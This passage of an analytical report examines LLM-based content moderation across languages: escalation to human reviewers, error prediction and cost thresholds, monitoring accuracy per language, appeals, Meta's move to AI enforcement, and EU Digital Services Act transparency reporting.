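These arguments don't rest on measurements, and there are replies to them. A local note can teach the model a new meaning within hours, although someone who knows the community has to notice the change. Human review does not guarantee accountability. A person removed the Iranian cartoon under confidential guidance, and the user's appeal was closed without review. A company can take responsibility for a model's decision much as it does for a contractor's, as long as it explains the decision and lets users appeal to someone who can reverse it.

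The case for passing a post to people is strongest when usage is changing or the community disputes the norm. It is much weaker when the post's meaning is clear and a clear rule plainly covers it.

Huang draws a similar line by asking what makes a platform's power over speech legitimate when no constitution or election authorizes it. In easy cases, users can reasonably expect accurate, fast and transparent decisions. In hard cases, people disagree about which decision is correct, so legitimacy depends on good reasons and a fair process that lets users take part. The model is then most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, finding context for reviewers, helping to explain decisions and making it easier for users to participate.

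In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) also recommend that models summarise evidence and draft explanations for reviewers. But they would let large models judge some "grey area" posts, such as sarcastic ones that smaller classifiers misread. This is compatible with Huang's position, because a sarcastic post can be hard to interpret and still have a clear answer under the policy.

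Huang also objected that models were too slow and expensive to use on easy cases. The model Yadav tested takes about a tenth of a second and costs $25 per million comments, so this objection is now much weaker.

A reviewer who reads the model's explanation before deciding may adopt an argument that is convincing but mistaken. It would be safer to show reviewers the background facts, let them decide, and only then show them the model's view.

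### Predicting when the model is wrong

To escalate the right posts, a platform needs some warning that a decision is unreliable. Bachar and colleagues built a separate error predictor for this purpose. Their system works in four steps:

1. The moderation model reads a post and a definition of the harm, then answers "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". It also states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.
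2. Software records the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers and calculates, for example, how far apart the top two were.
3. The error predictor, a simple regression model trained on decisions with known correct answers, combines all these signals into a probability that the moderation model is right.
4. The system accepts the decision if this probability is high enough and otherwise sends the post to a person.

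The two "inconclusive" answers distinguish problems with the post from problems with the policy. If a cropped photograph hides whether a protester is holding a gun, the evidence is inconclusive. If a post calls for a lawful execution and the rule does not mention executions, the definition is inconclusive. Bachar and colleagues propose sending posts with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers, and using posts with inconclusive definitions to update the policy or retrain the model.

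They tested the error predictor on 1,680 English texts and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares the predictor with the best of three simple signals based on answer probabilities. AUC here is the chance that a correct decision scores higher than a wrong one.

| Moderation model | English text, simple signal | English text, error predictor | Videos, simple signal | Videos, error predictor |
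|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On English text, the predictor improved on the simple signals for every model. With GPT-4o mini, it cut the share of decisions sent to people from 37% to 16%. On the videos, it helped with only three of the seven models, and errors were generally harder to predict. The videos differed from the texts in format and subject as well as language, and Bachar and colleagues do not report results for each language. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether the predictor works equally well in all twelve languages.

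They also did not test whether the model chose correctly between the two "inconclusive" answers, or whether sending the cases to different people improved the outcome. The model gave these answers in fewer than 5% of cases, so a platform that relied on them would miss many errors. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more confident but did not make its confidence more reliable. The models are all fairly old, and a platform would have to train a new predictor for its own model.

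### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the model's decision is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Trusting the model has an expected cost of pE. Escalating costs R, assuming that the reviewer always decides correctly. The platform should therefore escalate when

pE > R, or p > R / E

Bachar and colleagues set R/E at about 0.64, which is like paying 64 cents for a review that might prevent a $1 error. A review is worthwhile only if the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, a review would never be worthwhile, because a platform that knew a decision was 70% likely to be wrong could reverse it without a review.

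If a review costs 5% as much as an error, such as 50 cents against $10, the platform should escalate whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 5%. For a post with a 10% chance of error, trusting the model costs an expected $1, so the 50-cent review is cheaper. If a review instead costs 64 cents and an error costs $1, trusting the model on the same post costs an expected 10 cents, so the platform should let the model decide.

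Bachar and colleagues did not use this rule to set their threshold. They tried a range of values and kept the cheapest, which usually meant escalating when the predicted chance of error exceeded about 50%, not 64%. Part of the difference comes from their cost formula, which adds E for every error that gets through and also subtracts E for every error a reviewer catches. Escalation then has an expected cost of R − pE, and it pays when

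pE > R − pE, or p > R / 2E

This puts the threshold at 32%. The tuned value may be higher because the predictor's scores do not exactly match real error rates. For example, Bachar and colleagues removed many correct decisions from its training data to balance them against the errors.

Counting errors twice also makes the savings look larger. For GPT-4o mini on English text, the reported cost was $38 with the error predictor and $127 when every decision was trusted. But at the implied price, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The figures also imply about 50 missed errors, which would add about $42. That brings the total to about $123, only $4 less than trusting every decision. If reviews cost only 5% as much as errors, the same 148 reviews would cut the total by about 60%.

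The result therefore depends heavily on the cost the platform assigns to an error. Bachar and colleagues estimated the revenue lost when errors drive customers away. On a global platform, that method would assign a low cost to errors wherever users bring in little revenue. Reviewers may also cost more in a language with few trained moderators. Both effects raise R/E, the cost of a review relative to the cost of an error, so the platform would review the fewest posts in some of the languages where its model is least reliable. A fairer approach is to base the cost of an error on the harm it does to people and use the same cost in every language.

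Wrongful removals and missed violations can also carry different penalties. Yadav set the penalty for a missed violation at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5. If v is the probability that a post violates the policy, leaving it up has an expected penalty of 5v and removing it has an expected penalty of 1 − v. Review has the lowest expected penalty when v is between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the platform removes the post automatically, even if there is a 45% chance that it is harmless. If the penalty for a wrongful removal were also 5, people would review every post with v between 10% and 90%.

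All these thresholds assume that the reviewer is right. If the reviewer has a probability q of being wrong, escalation costs R + qE, and it pays only when

p − q > R / E

With a ratio of 0.05 and a reviewer who is wrong a quarter of the time, the model's chance of error would have to exceed 30% to justify review. For the post demanding a lawful execution, q has no meaning because the policy supports neither decision over the other. The cost rule can show when a more reliable reading is worth paying for, but it can't determine whose norms should apply.

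### Confidence does not show where people disagree

Yadav tested whether a small commercial model is least confident about the comments that divide people, using 142,658 English comments and the share of human raters who had called each one toxic. The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment in a single call. One was whether the comment was toxic, six were about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

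Yadav compared two warning signs. The first was low confidence, meaning that the model's probability for the main question was close to 50%. The second was high spread, meaning that its answers to the six questions about kinds of toxicity were uncertain on average, as measured by entropy. He checked how well each sign identified the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most, and how much money it would save if used to decide which comments to escalate.

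| Way of choosing comments to escalate | AUC for finding disagreement | Cost score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| High spread over six questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Perfect information | – | 0.417 |

The model's confidence was useless for finding disagreement among raters. For one sarcastic comment about the victims of a shooting, the model estimated a 96% probability of toxicity, but only 30% of raters called it toxic. The spread over sub-questions was much better at finding disagreement but did almost nothing to reduce costs.

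The two goals differ because a mistake on a comment that divides raters does not necessarily carry a high penalty. Under Yadav's penalties, removing a comment that half the raters find toxic adds 0.5, the same as a review, so escalating it does not lower the total.

Using the model's confidence to choose which comments to pass to people did well on cost, partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity. When it gave a 50% probability that a comment was toxic, only about 24% of raters agreed. That happened to be close to 17%, the point at which removing a comment and leaving it up have the same expected cost. Correcting the probabilities and calculating the expected cost directly worked just as well, and should be safer if the costs change.

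The sub-question method may not transfer either. On 7,599 comments from another dataset, on hate speech, the spread detected disagreement barely better than chance (0.52). In a smaller comparison, the spread helped a general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, but did worse than confidence for Perspective, a specialised toxicity classifier. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets also failed, so the questions have to match what people disagree about.

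For the slogan rule, a platform could ask whether the phrase literally calls for a death, whether local speakers would take it that way, whether the target faces a current threat, and whether the author is quoting someone else. It could then check, separately in each language, whether uncertain answers predict disagreement among its annotators. Yadav left other languages to future work, and the raters in his data judged whether content was toxic, not whether it broke a platform's detailed policy.

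### "Controversial" as a third answer

Some guard models have a built-in label for doubtful cases. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". Controversial content is content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently across applications. Developers can treat it as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one.

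The Qwen Team's "controversial" label marks content whose classification changes with the mix of training examples. The team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with a larger proportion of safe examples and the other with a larger proportion of unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed. Some of this content will also divide people, but the method does not measure human disagreement, so the label alone may not be a good reason to send a case to a person.

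The label lets one model serve policies of different strictness. On a test with permissive standards, a version with the label reached an F1 of 80.9 in loose mode, compared with 71.1 for a version with only two labels.

However, the effect of the label varies greatly by language. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on a multilingual set of chatbot prompts.

| Language | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe | Drop |
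|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 11.5 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 | 28.2 |
| Korean | 86.2 | 54.9 | 31.3 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 44.9 |

In Arabic, the model evidently labeled many harmful prompts controversial instead of unsafe. A platform that took no action on posts with that label would miss far more violations in Arabic than in Spanish. If it sent those posts to reviewers instead, its Arabic team would receive many that were harmful but not really in dispute.

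The "controversial" label also covers a lot of harmless content. When Sabadin and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model on harmless posts that resemble hate speech, it classified 40% to 50% of them as unsafe in ten of eleven languages. Counting "controversial" posts as flagged too raised this to between 78% and 85%. The figure for Hindi written in Latin letters was 68%. Ordinary posts would trigger the label less often than these deliberately difficult ones, but the label is still better suited to adjusting strictness than to choosing cases for human review.

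### Reviewers from outside the culture

A platform may have nobody available who knows the language of an escalated post. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, tested whether outsiders could help if a model supplied the background. Two reviewers from Indonesia and one from Germany read English translations of 171 Korean comments that required cultural knowledge to judge.

GPT-4o first searched the web and wrote a factual note on each comment, without saying whether it was offensive. Three copies of the model then voted. If they agreed, their decision was final, and if they split, the three people decided by majority.

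The outsiders needed the notes. In a pilot, reviewers marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because of the phrase "root out". Koreans widely condemn those who collaborated with Japanese colonial rule, and the Korean annotators had not found the comment offensive. In another small test of 12 comments, the notes raised the outsiders' accuracy from 22% to 61%.

In the main experiment, the copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 28 comments. The outsiders decided 75% of these correctly, while the individual copies got between 43% and 61% right. But the copies also agreed on the wrong answer for 31 of the other 143 comments, and no person saw those. Those 31 errors made up more than four-fifths of the system's 38 mistakes.

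Many of these hidden mistakes concerned comments that had divided the Korean annotators. GPT-4o's unanimous decisions were wrong 13% of the time when all three annotators had agreed, and 45% of the time when they had split two to one. Some of the errors in the split cases may not be real, since the "correct" answer was only the view of two people out of three. But the pattern matches Yadav's finding that a model's confidence can be high when people are unsure.

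This small study of one language, which used an old model, suggests that outsiders with good notes can help when a reviewer only lacks facts but are a poor substitute for local people when the dispute is about values. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. If there are no such reviewers, the platform should at least choose its default action openly and tell the user that no speaker of the language has reviewed the post.

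### Where each case should go

A reviewer who receives a post marked only "uncertain" has to work out why before deciding anything. The platform can save time by attaching the suspected cause of the uncertainty, while letting the reviewer change it.

| Cause | Typical warning sign | Who decides | What goes back into the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear text | The model does not recognise a phrase, or different translations produce different decisions | A reviewer who knows the language and the place | A local note with the meaning, an owner and a review date |
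| Unclear rule | People agree on what the post means but cite different clauses | The policy's authors, with advice from reviewers in several languages | Clearer wording and an example on each side of the line |
| Clashing norms | People understand the post and the rule but disagree about what is acceptable | A panel from the affected communities, with a named person at the platform responsible for the ruling | A global rule, a published regional rule or an instruction to keep sending such posts to people |

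The meaning of the new chant built on a local word for slaughter is unclear. A speaker of the language might recognise it as a football song that protesters have adapted. The reviewer decides what to do with the post, and a second speaker checks the proposed note, because a mistake in it would affect every later post that uses the chant. If the post names a target and a time, the platform can hide it during the review. Otherwise, leaving it up usually does less harm.

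When a user repeats a militia leader's call to kill a judge and adds a thumbs-up, it is unclear whether the policy's exception for reporting applies. Asking more moderators would not resolve that ambiguity, and even agreement between them may not prove that a rule is clear. In a case about news coverage of terrorist groups, two reviewers both found a violation, and the Oversight Board took this as a sign that Meta's ban on praise and its exception for reporting were poorly understood. The policy writers should decide how the exception applies to comments that express approval, then rerun the matched cases in every language.

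The demand for a lawful execution involves clashing norms, so the panel should include people from both countries, including some who hold minority views there. If the panel doesn't agree, the person responsible has to choose, publish the reasons and explain how users can challenge the ruling. This follows Huang's view of what makes hard decisions legitimate, and it answers part of Neumann and colleagues' objection about accountability.

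If the platform chooses to leave the question open, the model should answer UNCLEAR for all such posts. Otherwise, a person might review a user's post in one country while the same post from a user in another country is removed automatically.

Reviewers should not turn every ruling into a permanent instruction. A decision about one post about an execution may depend on details such as whether a court has already passed sentence. The policy team needs to state which details matter before the model applies the ruling to other posts.

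### Escalation rates by language

An average escalation rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose the platform tests the model on 1,000 difficult posts in each language, all with settled reference decisions, and records what the model would have decided on the posts it escalated.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the model would get wrong | 60 | 120 |
| Posts it escalates | 100 | 40 |
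| Errors among the escalated posts | 45 | 20 |
| Errors among the posts it decides alone | 15 of 900 (1.7%) | 100 of 960 (10.4%) |

The model seems to need less help in B, but it is wrong there twice as often and rarely gives a warning. This can also happen when a model does not recognise a local idiom and confidently treats the post as harmless. The platform should therefore compare the escalation rate with the errors in the cases the model decides itself.

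A high escalation rate can also be unfair. If the model escalates 4,000 posts a week in B and the reviewers there can handle only 1,500, the backlog grows by 2,500 a week. Users in B wait longer, and tired reviewers may start approving whatever the model suggests. The platform can hire more reviewers, write local notes for the phrases that cause most escalations, or let the model make more decisions of the less harmful kind.

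One threshold for all languages will not fix these differences if the same score means different error rates in different languages. A predicted 5% chance of error might correspond to an actual rate of 5% in language A and 15% in language B, particularly if most of the predictor's training examples came from A. The platform needs enough labelled decisions in each language to compare predicted and actual errors and adjust the scores before it applies the cost rule. Where it has too few, it should send a larger share of posts to people until it has enough.

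## Checking consistency in live use

The platform has to keep measuring consistency after launch, separately in each language, because a test before launch covers only one version of the model and one set of posts. By the following month, protesters in Country A may have a new chant, the supplier may have updated the model, and the policy team may have edited a clause.

### What changes after launch

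Slang changes fastest where people try to get around the rules or mock someone in power. The local notes now explain the slogan and its short form, but they won't cover the next variant when it first appears.

The model can change too, as Copilot did when it began blocking far fewer election questions within three months. A platform that rents its model from another company could see a similar shift in its moderation decisions.

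Live posts are also messier than test cases. A user may start a sentence in Hindi, finish it in English and write all of it in Latin letters. Guard models handled Hindi in Latin letters very badly in Sabadin and colleagues' tests. If language-detection software labels these posts as English, the model's mistakes on them are averaged into its English results, where they are hard to notice.

### A routine for monitoring

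**Random samples.** Each week, local staff should judge a sample of live posts in each language without seeing the model's decisions. The sample has to include posts the model left up, since that is where the missed violations are. Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. The platform can instead sample separately from posts the model removed, posts it nearly removed and posts it considered harmless, and then scale up the results. A week in Language B might look like this:

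| Model's decision | Posts that week | Posts reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2,000 | 200 | 30 | 300 |
| Left up, score near the threshold | 8,000 | 200 | 20 | 800 |
| Left up, low score | 90,000 | 400 | 2 | 450 |

About 15% of the removals were wrong. The model removed an estimated 1,700 violations and missed 1,250, or about 42% of the total. The estimate in the last row is very uncertain, because two errors in 400 posts are compatible with anything from about 120 to 1,600 missed violations. The platform would need to combine several weeks of data to narrow the range. It still can't skip these low-scoring posts, because a model that does not recognise a local idiom for killing someone will give a post that uses it a low score.

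The reviewers should also record each post's language, with a separate category for mixed-language posts, so that the results do not depend on the detection software.

The platform should rerun its 500 matched cases whenever the model, the policy or the local notes change, and once a month in case a supplier has made an unannounced change. It should compare the new decisions with the old ones in each language, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. An update that corrects 20 decisions in language A and introduces 15 errors in language B improves overall accuracy but makes the service worse for B's users.

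Most of the set should stay the same so that results remain comparable, but the platform can add new cases from the weekly samples. It should keep some cases hidden from the people who write the local notes.

**Appeals.** For each language, the platform should record how many removals users appeal and how many it reverses.

Suppose 10% of removals in a language are normally wrong, and staff check 200 removals a week. They will find 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. If an alarm goes off at 29 errors, roughly two standard deviations above the average, a platform that runs this check in 20 languages will get nearly 30 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 33 cuts this to about three, but it also slows the detection of real problems. If the true error rate rises to 15%, the alarm has about a 31% chance of going off each week, so it will take about three weeks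 on average to go off.

An alarm for changes will never go off in a language that the model has served badly since launch, so the platform also needs a maximum error rate that applies to every language. It should decide in advance what happens when a language exceeds either limit. For example, it could restore the previous version of the model or have people review all removals in that language until someone finds the cause.

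### Why appeals alone mislead

Appeals are easy to count, but people in different places appeal at different rates. Some may not appeal because they don't trust the platform, don't understand the form, or fear drawing attention to a political post. In the next example, the platform grants every justified appeal.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 500 | 1,500 |
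| Share of wrongful removals that users appeal | 40% | 5% |
| Reversals | 200 | 75 |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 2% | 0.75% |

The model makes three times as many wrongful removals in B, but the reversal rate makes B look better.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose using reversals as a minimum instead of an estimate. If R is the number of reversals and ε is the share of them that were not real corrections, such as goodwill gestures, then the number of wrongful removals, F, satisfies

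F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

This holds however few people appeal. Suppose the platform had promised that at most 1.5% of its removals would be wrong. In A, the 200 reversals show that it broke this promise, unless more than a quarter were not real corrections. In B, the 75 reversals don't show whether it kept the promise, and Agarwal and colleagues insist that a platform should not report such a result as evidence that it did. They also point out that groups that appeal less get less protection from this check.

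The method works only if the reversals concern the same removals that the platform is counting and the second reviewer applies the same policy to the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, present the theory but have not tried the method on real records.

Reversals can also fall without decisions getting better. A platform can lower the number by granting fewer appeals. If the second reviewer misreads a phrase the same way the model did, the appeal fails and the mistake never appears in the figures. A reviewer who followed Meta's old guidance would have upheld the removal of "marg bar Khamenei". A new appeals process can also change the figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has agreed to make complaints easier to file in the EU, so its appeal rates there may rise even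 if its decisions stay the same.

Missed violations are harder to find this way, because an author has no reason to appeal when a post stays up, so someone else has to report it. Confirmed reports give a minimum number of missed violations. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform makes a million removals and later confirms 140,000 reports of violations it had left up. Even if every removal was correct, the platform caught at most 87.7% of violations. But some violations may never be reported, such as a call for violence in a group whose members all agree with it.

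Users in the EU can also take disputes to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the centre judged platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, which included both removing too much and removing too little. Users chose which cases to bring, so the cases show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how common each kind is.

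### An earlier warning: Arabic and Hebrew

One policy can work unevenly in two languages, as it did at Meta. In 2022, BSR, a consultancy that Meta had hired, published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*. The report concluded that Meta had removed too much Arabic content, including legitimate posts by Palestinians, and too little Hebrew content. BSR found practical causes but no intention to discriminate. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

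Meta then built a Hebrew classifier, but after the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was not using it on Instagram comments because it had too little data. Meta had also lowered the score needed to hide comments posted in the Palestinian territories from 80% to 25%. If those scores were accurate probabilities, a comment that scored 25% would be harmless three times out of four. Testing the classifier alone would have missed both problems, because they came from where Meta used it and what threshold it set.

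*Meta's Broken Promises* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) documents 1,050 removals and other restrictions from that autumn. All but one affected peaceful posts in support of Palestinians. Because Human Rights Watch had asked users to send in cases, the collection cannot show how often Meta made such mistakes or how its treatment of Hebrew posts compared. Weekly random samples in both languages could have shown this.

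### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

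According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), each system must consistently outperform existing methods in tests against the decisions of Meta's most experienced reviewers before it takes over. Meta then monitors the system's accuracy. People still write the policies and make the final decision when users appeal the disabling of their accounts.

Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. This claim is about coverage and includes no error rates. The 98% may also include Quechua speakers, for example, only because they speak Spanish. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, misstates the claim as covering 98% of the languages that people online speak, which would be far more impressive.

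By November, some employees were describing the change as a failure. The Guardian's Aisha Down reported that Meta had cut its content review staff deeply. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes her report that "skeleton teams" remained, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. According to Harrison Dupré's summary of the same report, employees said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. If correction is harder, a fall in reversals at Meta would not be good evidence of fewer wrongful removals.

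Meta rejected this account. It told the Guardian that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

Both sides could be right. In this invented example, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Other languages | 100 | 150 | +50% |
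| All languages | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Meta's statement does not show whether its results look like this. It gives no figures for individual languages, does not explain how much each one counts towards the average, and does not separate wrongful removals from other mistakes. A model that outperforms human reviewers in every language could still perform badly in some, if the reviewers it replaced were poor in those languages. The employees were anonymous and gave examples and impressions, not error rates.

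In March, Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, gives precision only as a global figure.

The staff cuts also matter for monitoring, because checking live decisions requires people who know each language and place. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the civil society network APC, notes that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included jobs on its platform safety teams. APC expects the effects to be worst in the Global South, where online abuse has repeatedly turned into offline persecution after moderation failed.

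### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main law that requires platforms to publish moderation accuracy by language. Twice a year, platforms with at least 45 million EU users must report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Since July 2025, a common template has included fields for accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), precision and recall, and for an explanation of how the platform calculated them.

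The requirement does not extend to Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish or Hindi, although millions of people in the EU speak these languages.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports under the template, which cover the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which is a poor substitute for language, since Belgium has three official languages and people speak German in several countries. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of its content.

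The table shows each platform's overall figures. The last column is a calculation from them, explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24 languages | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 languages | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 languages | About 7% |
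| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | 7 languages | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | Countries | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Countries | Impossible |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | Countries | About 1% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | None | About 74% |

(In another passage, Trujillo and colleagues list LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by country.)

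If all three figures describe the same set of posts, they determine what share of those posts were violations. Call accuracy A, precision P, recall R and the share of violations v. The model misses v(1 − R) of all posts and wrongly flags vR(1 − P)/P. Together these errors must equal 1 − A, so

v = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

For TikTok this gives 0.082 / 0.085, or about 96%. Almost every post behind its figures must have been a violation, compared with at most about one in a hundred on Facebook. TikTok may have measured its system on posts already flagged as suspicious, which would leave out the violations that nobody noticed. Its recall of 0.94, compared with Facebook's 0.52, is therefore not evidence that it catches more violations.

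Snapchat's figures give a share above 100%, so they cannot describe a single set of posts. They may be averages of separate results. YouTube's accuracy is 98.9%, but a system that removed nothing would score the same on those posts. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube's recall for ads was 0.9996, and they question whether its two recall figures mean the same thing.

A breakdown into 24 languages does not solve this problem, because the law doesn't specify what platforms should calculate accuracy from. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could review a random sample or report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned on appeal. In the invented appeals example, the appeals method would give 98% accuracy in A and 99.25% in B, even though the model makes three times as many wrongful removals in B.

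Comparing Danish with Greek on Facebook is therefore more reliable than comparing Danish on Facebook with Danish on LinkedIn, if Meta samples both languages the same way. A reader would still need to know how many posts Meta checked in each language.

Regulators know about the inconsistencies. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* describes a meeting on 2 December 2026 at which platforms and national authorities discussed data quality. The platforms promised to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible. The Commission could make the figures much more useful by requiring random samples of both removed and remaining posts, and the number of posts checked in each language.

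### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks for public comments on topics including languages with little training data, when to send cases to people, how appeals should work and how to audit these systems. The Board sees possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in smaller languages, but warns of bias, invented reasoning and poor handling of sarcasm and coded language.

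One submission came from CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism and analyses posts in Arabic and English. It is mainly concerned about missed violations. It cites an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. The pun depends on English, but the emoji can appear in a post in any language, so a local note that the model sees only with English posts would not be enough.

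Digital rights groups tend to worry more about wrongful removals. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls for accountability to keep up with automation and cites a leaked figure on mistakes by Meta's system for detecting terrorist content. Publishing only one kind of error would leave either these groups or CyberWell without the evidence they need.

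The Oversight Board has an advantage over both, because Meta has given it early, confidential access to the new system as it is introduced. The Board says its report will draw on what it learned from that access. Meta has refused the Board's request to publish classifier accuracy by language, so an important test of the inquiry will be whether the report can include error rates for individual languages.
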